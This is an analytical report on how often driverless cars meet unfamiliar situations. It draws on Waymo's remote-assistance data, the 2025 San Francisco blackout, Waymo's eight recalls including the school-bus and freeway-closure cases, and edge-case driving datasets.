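When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous scene, its software sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sends back information or a suggested path, on average within seconds. The software stays in control throughout, and most of the time it resolves the question before the answer arrives. It can also reject the answer. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

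Most of the companies do not let remote staff drive the vehicles. Tesla does, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stranded car at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, but says nobody has used it outside training.

The companies also have to plan for requests for help that nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. A taxi in the middle of a city junction has fewer safe places to stop.

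### What a log of requests would include and miss

Many requests for remote help don't involve anything unfamiliar. Waymo's cars send requests for context even when the software could confidently proceed, and the simplest requests are for checks on whether the car is occupied or clean. Counting every request would therefore overstate, perhaps many times over, how often the cars encounter something unfamiliar.

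The log would also miss every situation that the software misreads with high confidence. The Waymo cars that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes had presumably not recognized the closure, since a car that registered uncertainty should have slowed down or requested help. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that such incidents led the state to bar Waymo from its freeways. These undetected errors are more dangerous than the ones that prompt a request for help, and counting too many routine checks doesn't compensate for leaving them out.

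A falling request rate is ambiguous for the same reason. New software that assigns higher confidence to its decisions will request help less often, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Of the seven companies, only Motional, which develops robotaxis, gave a breakdown by cause. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. After Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects, that share fell to about 6%. If other requests stayed equally common per mile, requests about obstacles fell by 99% and total requests by 89%. But if the total stayed the same, other requests became about nine times as common. Motional did not say which is closer to the truth.

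The change shows how broad a kind of situation can be, since a vehicle that gets better at steering around objects may be able to handle a skip, a fallen branch and a heap of sand.

### How often cars ask

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile. Without a number, readers can't tell whether requests fell by a third or by 99%.

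Cruise, a robotaxi company that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, was more open in 2023. According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive said the cars had remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and the company later said a session typically occurred every four to five miles. At an average speed of 12 miles per hour, a session would have lasted about 25 seconds to a minute. Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, so each assistant would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

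Cruise said that its cars often started remote help sessions proactively, so a session did not always mean that a car was in trouble. Remote help did not prevent every problem, however. By August 16, 2023, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, including some in which cars stopped in traffic lanes and stayed there for minutes or hours.

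Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its remote agents can answer requests from its cars. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or 10.6 seconds per mile. If they answered requests without pause and each answer took 30 seconds, they could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. The limit would be about one per mile with 10-second answers and one every 5.7 miles with one-minute answers.

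The true rate of answered requests must be lower than the limit, because agents spend some time waiting and the 70 include an emergency team that also handles collisions and towing. But the limit doesn't apply to requests that the car resolves before anyone answers. If nine out of ten requests are resolved this way and take up no agent time, the cars could be sending requests at ten times that limit.

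Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty, more than twice as many as Cruise had. That suggests Waymo's cars need less human time than Cruise's did, although not all 3,000 of Waymo's cars are on the road at once.

### Counting stops instead

California collects a narrower measure. In 2024, the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless passenger services, decided that companies must report "stoppage events". These are stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

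Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 "remote assistance stops" for Waymo in California in the third quarter of 2026. These are probably the CPUC's stoppage events. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in that quarter, so they made 4.9 such stops per thousand miles, or about one every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter.

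If each of those stops involved a new kind of situation, Waymo would be meeting about 4,900 new kinds per million miles. That upper limit is over 90 times as high as the one from Waymo's disengagement reports, so it is almost useless for estimating how often new kinds occur. Nearly all of the roughly 1,800 stops a day must be repeats of familiar problems. In some, the car may not have needed help, because Waymo argues that only an expert reviewing the stop can tell whether it did.

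A description of each stop would be far more useful than the total. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the CPUC's files, lists one row per quarter in Waymo's public file of stoppage incidents, which suggests that Waymo withholds the details. Zoox's file for the second quarter of 2026 has 935 rows for driverless service, against 50,433 rows of trips, or 1.9 stops per 100 trips. Waymo had about 4 per 100 in the following quarter. But a trip row is not necessarily a completed trip, and the two companies may not count stops in the same way.

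### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars began stopping at intersections and in traffic lanes. At a hearing on January 9, Waymo's representative declined to tell officials how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

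Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. In the remaining stops, people had to retrieve the car.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes they first ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In the San Francisco outage, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a company statement that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

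At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It had already started calling some back at about 3 p.m., because its own facilities had lost power too.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. It identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted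 53 minutes.

Not all of this was due to slow answers. At about 2:20 p.m., well before requests surged, firefighters reached the substation where the outage had started and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Waymo notes that its 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as cars held up in ordinary traffic. But SFMTA thinks its own count of incidents is too low, because city staff put their regular duties ahead of paperwork.

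### Why 70 agents can be plenty and then far too few

The average number of agents a fleet needs at once is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose that 40 of 70 agents are busy on average. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.3. The chance that more than 70 are in progress at a given moment is then less than one in 100,000. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would conclude that 70 agents were enough.

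In a blackout the requests have a common cause, so they are not independent. Suppose the agents can answer 70 extra requests a minute, and each car in the dark area asks for help after every four minutes of driving. With 280 cars, the agents just keep up. With 829, each car gets an answer about every 12 minutes, after four minutes of driving and nearly eight of waiting. These numbers are invented, but such a threshold does exist, so a fleet a third of the size could have gone through the same blackout without revealing the problem.

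Waymo's published figures suggest that the total number of requests did not cause the delays. Ten agents could have handled a 30-second request for each of the 7,000 crossings if the requests had been spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m. The requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer than usual, or gone to a small group of agents with the right certification. Waymo described a "concentrated spike". The delays may also have compounded, since a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help too.

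A day like this barely changes an average rate per mile. Platform Aeronaut lists 24.7 million miles of driving by Waymo in California in the last quarter of 2025. At the later rate of 4.9 stops per thousand miles, the company would have had about 121,000 stops in that quarter, and the blackout's 1,593 would have added only 1.3%. But the excess was large in the affected area. Even if all 829 cars had driven for the full 11 hours at 10 miles per hour, the same rate would give about 450 stops, and chance would rarely change that number by more than about 40.

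The blackout is a clear case of correlated novelty, and it does not fit the model in which each kind of situation has a rate per mile, because citywide blackouts happen at a rate per year. If Waymo doubled its fleet in San Francisco, it would have twice as many cars in each blackout but no more blackouts. Driving more miles in the same city therefore would not reveal the weakness sooner, though driving in more cities would. Testing cars one at a time would not have revealed it at all, because each car could cross a dark junction as long as remote staff quickly answered any request for help.

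Waymo told the CPUC that the circumstances presented "a novel challenge". San Francisco replied that blackouts and earthquakes will happen and that companies should have to plan for them. The city has the better argument, because Waymo already had a rule for dark signals and could have worked out how many requests a large outage would produce. Waymo had also had a warning during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

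Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next blackout. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder test because it could prompt many types of request at once, and reducing those about traffic signals would relieve only part of the load.

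### When the answer is wrong

Remote assistants need to give correct answers as well as fast ones. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Every company in Markey's inquiry had said its software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows the limits of that protection. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But when it requests a person's interpretation of a scene, its own is uncertain, so it may have no independent grounds for rejecting the answer.

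Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have given the assistant an outdated picture. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad. A bus loading children looks much the same a quarter of a second later, so a human mistake seems more likely unless the connection was far slower than usual.

A log could record the Austin encounter as a success, because the car detected a difficulty, asked for help, received an answer and drove on. Over 96% of the stops during the San Francisco blackout also ended with the car driving on, but that figure does not measure how many of the cars then acted correctly.

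### The first immobilization reports

California's new immobilization reports could provide some of this missing information. The first were due by the end of September 2026, but the California DMV does not appear to have published any figures from them by early December.

Companies use California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* to report where and when a car got stuck, for how long, and what they tried before sending someone to move it. They must also enter a code if the car blocked emergency vehicles or if several vehicles were involved. Analysts could use the codes, dates and places to count a blackout as one occasion instead of dozens of separate failures. The form has no list of causes, so anyone sorting the events by kind of situation will depend on the written narrative, which was the weak point of the disengagement reports.

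The reports will also leave out most stops, because a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car. SFMTA estimates that at most 64 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout required that. The other 1,500 or so would not appear, even if a car blocked a junction for ten minutes while waiting for an answer.

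## What recalls and incident reports show about new and repeated failures

Companies rarely publish why a particular car stopped or asked for help. But when a failure leads to a crash, a traffic citation or a recall, somebody usually writes an account of it. These accounts are few, though some are detailed enough to show whether the failure was of a new kind or one the company thought it had already fixed.

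### Who records a failure

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or, for self-driving vehicles, a vehicle needed towing. They report lesser self-driving crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28.

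The earlier version had no damage threshold, so a drop in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could come from the amendment alone. Companies may also mark the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain as confidential. Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in 2025. Readers need the version to tell whether a car had received an earlier fix, and the narrative to tell whether that fix was relevant.

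The order also covers only crashes. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone causes no report.

Recall filings fill some of that gap. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to describe to NHTSA the defect, the events that led to the recall decision, and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) first stated that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 cars off the road, which the station had to correct. The filings seldom give a measure of exposure, such as how many school buses the cars had passed correctly. Waymo also left the form's box for the cause of the defect empty in its 2026 filings on flooded roads and freeway works.

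NHTSA can also investigate without waiting for a company to find a defect. It opened its school-bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), because of media reports, after someone in Atlanta filmed a violation. Most known violations come from Austin, where all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A city without such cameras could have had as many violations without anyone recording them.

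The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit group compiles mainly from press reports, covers all kinds of AI failures. Its editors treat an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the system, causes and harm are the same, which is close to grouping events by the fix they need. But journalists lose interest in a failure after it has happened many times, so a count from the database would exaggerate the share of failures that are new.

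### Waymo's eight recalls

Waymo has the longest series of recalls of any driverless fleet. The June 2026 recall was its sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Two more followed in November.

The first recall came after two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*). Waymo told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks had led the software to mispredict where the pickup would go. Waymo had updated all the cars by the end of January (Shepardson, 2024, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*).

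In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024) reports that the software had given the pole a "low damage score". Waymo changed the software and the map, and all 672 cars had the remedy by June 6 (NHTSA, 2024). Also in May 2024, NHTSA was asking about other collisions with stationary objects (The Washington Times, 2024). In May 2025, Waymo issued a recall over 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, a weakness it had addressed in an update the previous November.

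The flood recall followed one event on April 20, 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely.

One of the November recalls concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car obeyed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed.

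The table lists all eight. In most cases, the number of vehicles is close to the size of the driverless fleet, because the cars share their software. The last column is a judgement about whether designers could have listed the situation before launch.

| Date | Situation | Events | Vehicles | Remedy | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | 2 collisions, same truck | 444 | Software | Towing yes, the angle less so |
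| June 2024 | Utility pole beside a pull-over spot | 1 collision | 672 | Software and map | Yes |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 16 collisions | 1,212 | Software | Yes |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 12 citations | 3,067 | Software | Yes |
| May 2026 | Flooded faster roads | 1 | 3,791 | Restricted operation, final fix pending | Yes |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 13 | 3,871 | Software and operational changes | Yes |
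| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, final fix pending | Yes, and recalled in June |
| November 2026 | Officer directing traffic, briefly hidden | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software | Officer yes, the obstruction perhaps |

These incidents were all more ordinary than the woman chasing a duck with a broom. Hindsight makes most things look foreseeable, but any reasonable list of what a car will meet would include tow trucks, poles, gates, school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers. A list detailed enough to include pickups towed backwards at an angle, or officers who disappear behind a passing van, would have been much longer.

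In at least four of the eight cases, the car detected the thing it mishandled. It mispredicted the path of the towed pickup, underestimated the damage from hitting the pole, stopped for the school bus but then drove on, and did not stop for the flood. More images of these hazards would not obviously have helped in any of these cases.

Waymo issued two recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. The fleet grew tenfold over the period, which could explain the rise by itself. Eight recalls are far too few to fit a curve, and one of the four in 2026 largely overlaps with another.

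### Freeway closures, before and after a fix

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, though its cars had driven on California freeways for years. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company prepared by generating synthetic scenarios that varied the car's behavior, other road users' actions and the conditions, and by working out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

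After the six Phoenix events of April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. After the seven Bay Area events of May 18, it took its cars off the freeways again. It decided on June 8 to issue a recall and began updating the software on June 16. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported.

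Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses documents from the next recall to describe what happened next. From October 1 to November 6, Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Three more occurred on November 9, when cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to overtake police holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

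California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, and that the latest incidents came after corrective actions for the May 18 incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). The company filed the new recall on November 19. While it works on a permanent remedy, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

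Waymo attributes the recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, and reports no collisions or injuries. The DMV describes a known failure that came back. The DMV's description is better at least for November 9, when a car drove into a freeway construction zone, which the June recall was supposed to prevent. The rolling roadblock is a different kind of situation by the test of a common fix, because it has no cones or fixed location and a better cone detector would not help. Waymo could still have foreseen it, because these roadblocks are a routine tactic of the police force with which it had worked out its procedures.

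It is harder to tell whether the June update helped. Thirteen events in 38 days came before it, and eleven in 40 days led to the second recall. Those rates are similar, but Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars met in either period, and the fleet was larger by the autumn. The published incidents in the later period begin on October 1. If the cars entered no closed lanes in the 14 weeks after they returned, something changed in October, perhaps the software, the routes or the amount of roadwork.

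Counting days instead of cars makes the autumn look worse, if anything. The thirteen spring events fell on three days, while the eleven autumn events could have fallen on as many as nine, depending on how the eight incidents among them were spread. But even nine days against three would be weak evidence that the risk had risen. If the risk were the same in both periods, autumn would still have at least nine of the twelve days about 7% of the time.

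### School buses in Austin

Waymo's filing on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the failure to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software has features that stop the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, it could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

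So an update introduced the fault. The features that triggered it were there before the update but had not caused this behavior. Engineers found the fault in October while looking into "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had also passed them before the release. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and told Axios that it believed the cars now did better than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

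Austin's school district disagreed in a letter that NHTSA has published. The district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had written that the updates were in place, though some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined.

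In early December, the district tried to help by providing a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and for four hours the district's staff did whatever the company asked. A Waymo spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the two sides had collected data on various light patterns and conditions, and that the cars' performance had materially improved since the update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations afterwards.

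The session may have failed to solve the problem for several reasons. Recordings of flashing lights can help a car recognise a stopped bus, but they don't help if the car already recognises the bus and then wrongly decides to move. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that makes the real situation confusing. Rare failures are easy to miss, too. If a car makes the mistake at one stopped bus in 500, a hundred staged encounters have an 18% chance of producing it at least once.

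Later violations did not all have the same cause. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus moved off because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so fixing how the software ranks its priorities would not have prevented the violation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that the Waymo car had been the first vehicle to stop, and that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

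By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, including five in the roughly five school weeks since the letter. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, seven or eight would have been expected in that time. Even if nothing had changed, the chance of five or fewer would be about 24%, so these numbers can't show whether the fix helped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix therefore didn't eliminate the incidents, but it may still have made them much less frequent. There were roughly 13 school weeks before the fix was complete and perhaps 35 in the year after it. If the incidents had split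 evenly between the two periods, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 63%.

NHTSA knows the totals but withholds them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's reading of the filing in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. That is strong evidence of improvement if cities were still issuing citations as before, because the earlier rate of twelve in the seven weeks to mid-November 2025 would have produced more than 30 over the school weeks from April to early November 2026. A later change may have worked where the first one had not.

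### Failures at other companies

In two well-known pedestrian crashes, designers had anticipated the situation but left out an essential part of it. Uber's engineers had prepared their test car for pedestrians in crosswalks, but not outside them.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it pulled over to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's engineers had anticipated crashes and programmed the car to seek a minimal risk condition after one, but they had not provided for a person trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a test programme of five million miles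 would have had a 61% to 95% chance of encountering no such crash.

In May 2025 a scooter rider collided with a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started moving again, without touching the rider, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. The event may have been new to Zoox's fleet, but the industry already knew that a person could end up on the ground beside a car, and Zoox's engineers could have read about Cruise's earlier case. Zoox issued a recall in December 2025 for a much more ordinary problem, after its cars had crossed the centre line near junctions 62 times in about 100 days.

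NHTSA's October 2025 investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human driver must supervise, covers several cars that ran red lights at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla made a change to address the problem at that junction. This was a sensible repair if the cause was specific to that junction, but if other junctions have similar signals, cars may still run red lights there.

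Chinese operators leave less of a public record. In August 2025, a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing. Videos and news stories covered the event, but without something like a recall filing, outsiders can't tell whether the car failed to detect the barriers, misjudged them or followed an outdated map.

### Three explanations for the same headlines

A company whose cars keep making the news for odd mistakes could have any of three problems. Its cars may meet many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. They may meet only a few kinds, but with so much variety in each that a fix for one example doesn't carry over to the next. Or the company's fixes may not work.

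The trend in failures cannot separate the last two. Suppose that one class of situation, such as freeway closures, initially causes failures at a rate $r$. If it consists of $m$ equally common variants, and each repair fixes only the variant that prompted it, the expected failure rate after $t$ miles is

$$m \times \frac{r}{m}\, e^{-rt/m} = r\,e^{-rt/m}$$

Suppose instead that all closures are alike, but each attempted repair succeeds with probability $1/m$. The chance that the weakness remains after $t$ miles is then $e^{-rt/m}$, and the expected failure rate is again $r\,e^{-rt/m}$. The expected failure rate therefore follows the same curve for five variants with perfect repairs as for one variant with repairs that work a fifth of the time.

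When a type of failure recurs after a software repair, engineers can investigate why by replaying recordings of the old events through the updated software. If the software makes the old mistake again, the repair failed. If it handles every old event but the cars still fail at new examples, that type of failure is more varied than the engineers assumed.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would help |
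|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail of kinds | Most failures are of kinds with no earlier record | Cars that can recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond safely |
| Variety within a known kind | New examples fail, while old recordings pass | Tests that vary the situation widely, and avoiding it until the cars pass them |
| Repairs that do not work | Old recordings still fail on the new software | Stricter checks before release, and a return to the older version if an update caused the fault |

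More road testing helps with all three, but not equally. If repairs don't work, more miles mostly repeat a mistake the engineers already know about. Perfecting the repair for school buses won't help with the next unusual event if rare events together cause a large share of failures.

Waymo's recent trouble seems to come more from variation within known kinds of situations and from incomplete fixes than from entirely new kinds. Its cars entered closed freeways and passed school buses after the company had issued fixes for both. Its interim restrictions for flooding were also not enough. *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the company paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio over flooded roads about a month after those restrictions. But recalls are a biased sample, because regulators and companies act on patterns, and a bizarre event that ends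 harmlessly leads to no filing. The fleet could also be meeting a heavy tail of strange but harmless situations.

Before its cars return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Replaying the 24 freeway events in the two recalls would test whether the repair works on those events. To test it on a wider variety of closures, the DMV would need ones that Waymo's engineers had not used in developing the repair. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent closures without a failure.

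## What edge-case datasets can and cannot measure

Recall filings cover only failures serious or frequent enough to make a company act. Researchers and companies also publish edge-case datasets, which collect images or short recordings of unusual scenes, most of which ended without harm. Engineers use them to train driving software and to test it on scenes that ordinary recordings seldom contain. These datasets sort thousands of scenes by type, but nearly all of them leave out the ordinary driving the scenes were picked from, so counting the scenes doesn't show how often each type occurs on the road.

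### How scenes get into a dataset

Some teams search stored driving logs for edge cases with rules, such as "the route changed because of a road closure". Others keep the scenes that a model fails to recognise or is unsure about, or have people or an AI model watch clips and score them. A few stage or fabricate the scenes. The Lost and Found dataset shows small objects in artificial scenes, and Fishyscapes pastes objects from web pictures into street images. Such datasets can test a detector, but nobody can use them to work out how often edge cases occur.

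The other methods could yield a frequency if the team also published how much driving it searched and how many relevant scenes it missed. Most teams don't. Rahmani and colleagues note that software on the car can pick out unusual scenes as they happen, which avoids storing large amounts of routine data. This saves money, but the frequency can't be calculated unless the operator also records the total mileage.

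### Waymo's figure of 0.03%

Waymo's search for rare driving scenes is the best documented. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each in *WOD-E2E* and state that such scenes occur with a frequency of less than 0.03% in daily driving. The figure comes from a case study of 6,391,012 miles of logs. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 of those miles, or 0.108%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. That leaves about 2,070 miles, or 0.032% of the total, which is slightly above the stated 0.03%.

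This is a share of miles for all types of scene together, so it doesn't show how often any one type occurs. If each scene lasts 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour, 2,070 miles contain about 15,000 scenes, or one for every 430 miles driven. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet about two a month. Waymo's test cars in California reported only one disengagement per 19,234 miles in 2025, so if they meet such scenes at a similar rate, they handle the great majority without a reported disengagement.

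Waymo sorts the scenes into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, maneuvers on multi-lane roads, maneuvers on single-lane roads, cut-ins by other vehicles, foreign objects and debris, special vehicles, "spotlight" and "others". Some of the search rules describe rare events, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a fire at the roadside, but others describe things that happen on most commutes, such as merging on a freeway. The spotlight category, the only one meant to include what the rules miss, contains challenging scenes that people selected by hand, using Google's AI model Gemini to search for unusual objects.

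Reviewers checked the miles that the rules selected, but Xu and colleagues report no check of the 6.38 million miles that the rules rejected. If one in 1,000 of those rejected miles was part of a scene that reviewers would have kept, the true share would be 0.13%, four times the published figure. The missing scenes would tend to be those for which nobody had thought to write a rule, and these matter most for estimating how often cars meet something unanticipated.

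Xu and colleagues also had Gemini score the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100, and Waymo's scored well above the others. But the prompt defined the rarity tiers by complexity and risk as well as by long-tail factors, so a dangerous but common scene could score highly.

### Long-tail shares from 0.03% to 20%

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents 1,500 images showing 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and traffic cones. Of these images, 1,057 come from a set of about a million taken in Chinese cities. To find them, software used laser scans to locate objects near the car, then discarded buildings, plants and other background, followed by anything an existing object detector recognised as a common type of road user. People looked through the remaining 10% or so of the images and kept about one in a hundred of those.

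*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Motional's cars in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. The team started with more than 100,000 clips from logs that engineers had already filtered. Gemini scored each clip from 1 to 10, and human experts reviewed those that scored at least 5 and accepted 82% of them. An unusual object qualified a clip only if it changed what the car did, for example by making it brake, so a duck that the car could safely ignore would not count. Even so, more than 80% of the final clips scored only 5 or 6, and 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10.

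| Dataset | Searched | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's case study | 6,391,012 miles | about 2,070 miles | 0.03% |
| CODA, Chinese images | about 1 million images | 1,057 images | 0.1% |
| nuReasoning | over 100,000 filtered clips | 20,000 clips | under 20% |

The largest share is about 600 times the smallest. The engineers' filter had presumably removed most of the routine miles before the count began, since normal driving made up only 44% of the scenario types among Motional's candidates. The difference therefore doesn't show that Motional's cars meet unusual events more often. Huang and colleagues also warn that their score ranges do not describe the natural frequency of events.

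*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* ranks the types of maneuver in nuScenes, a widely used general driving dataset, and treats those outside the most common 80% as long-tail. Driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of maneuvers there, so nearly everything else qualifies. Under this rule, any place with enough types of maneuver has a long tail, whatever the shape of its distribution. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also counts as long-tail, because the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h. The paper's own 1,000 scenes, recorded in Germany over two years, can't provide a better estimate of how often long-tail situations occur, because the drivers chose routes with many construction zones.

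### Counting objects in ordinary recordings

General driving datasets still contain ordinary scenes, so they should be better than edge-case datasets for counting how often things appear. *DrivIng* (2026) labels 12 classes of object, of which cars are the most common and animals and "other pedestrians" the least. But annotators who must choose from those 12 labels can't record any other kind of object. The ranking also counts an object again in every frame where it is labeled, so a cyclist who rides beside the car for a minute is counted many times. The paper also gives the number of separate objects, which is a better basis for an encounter rate.

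*SearchAD* (2026) labels rare objects and scenes without first selecting images, and counts how many images per 100,000 contain each class. It reports that these frequencies are often about a tenth of those in CODA, which are about a tenth of those for common classes in BDD100K, a general driving dataset.

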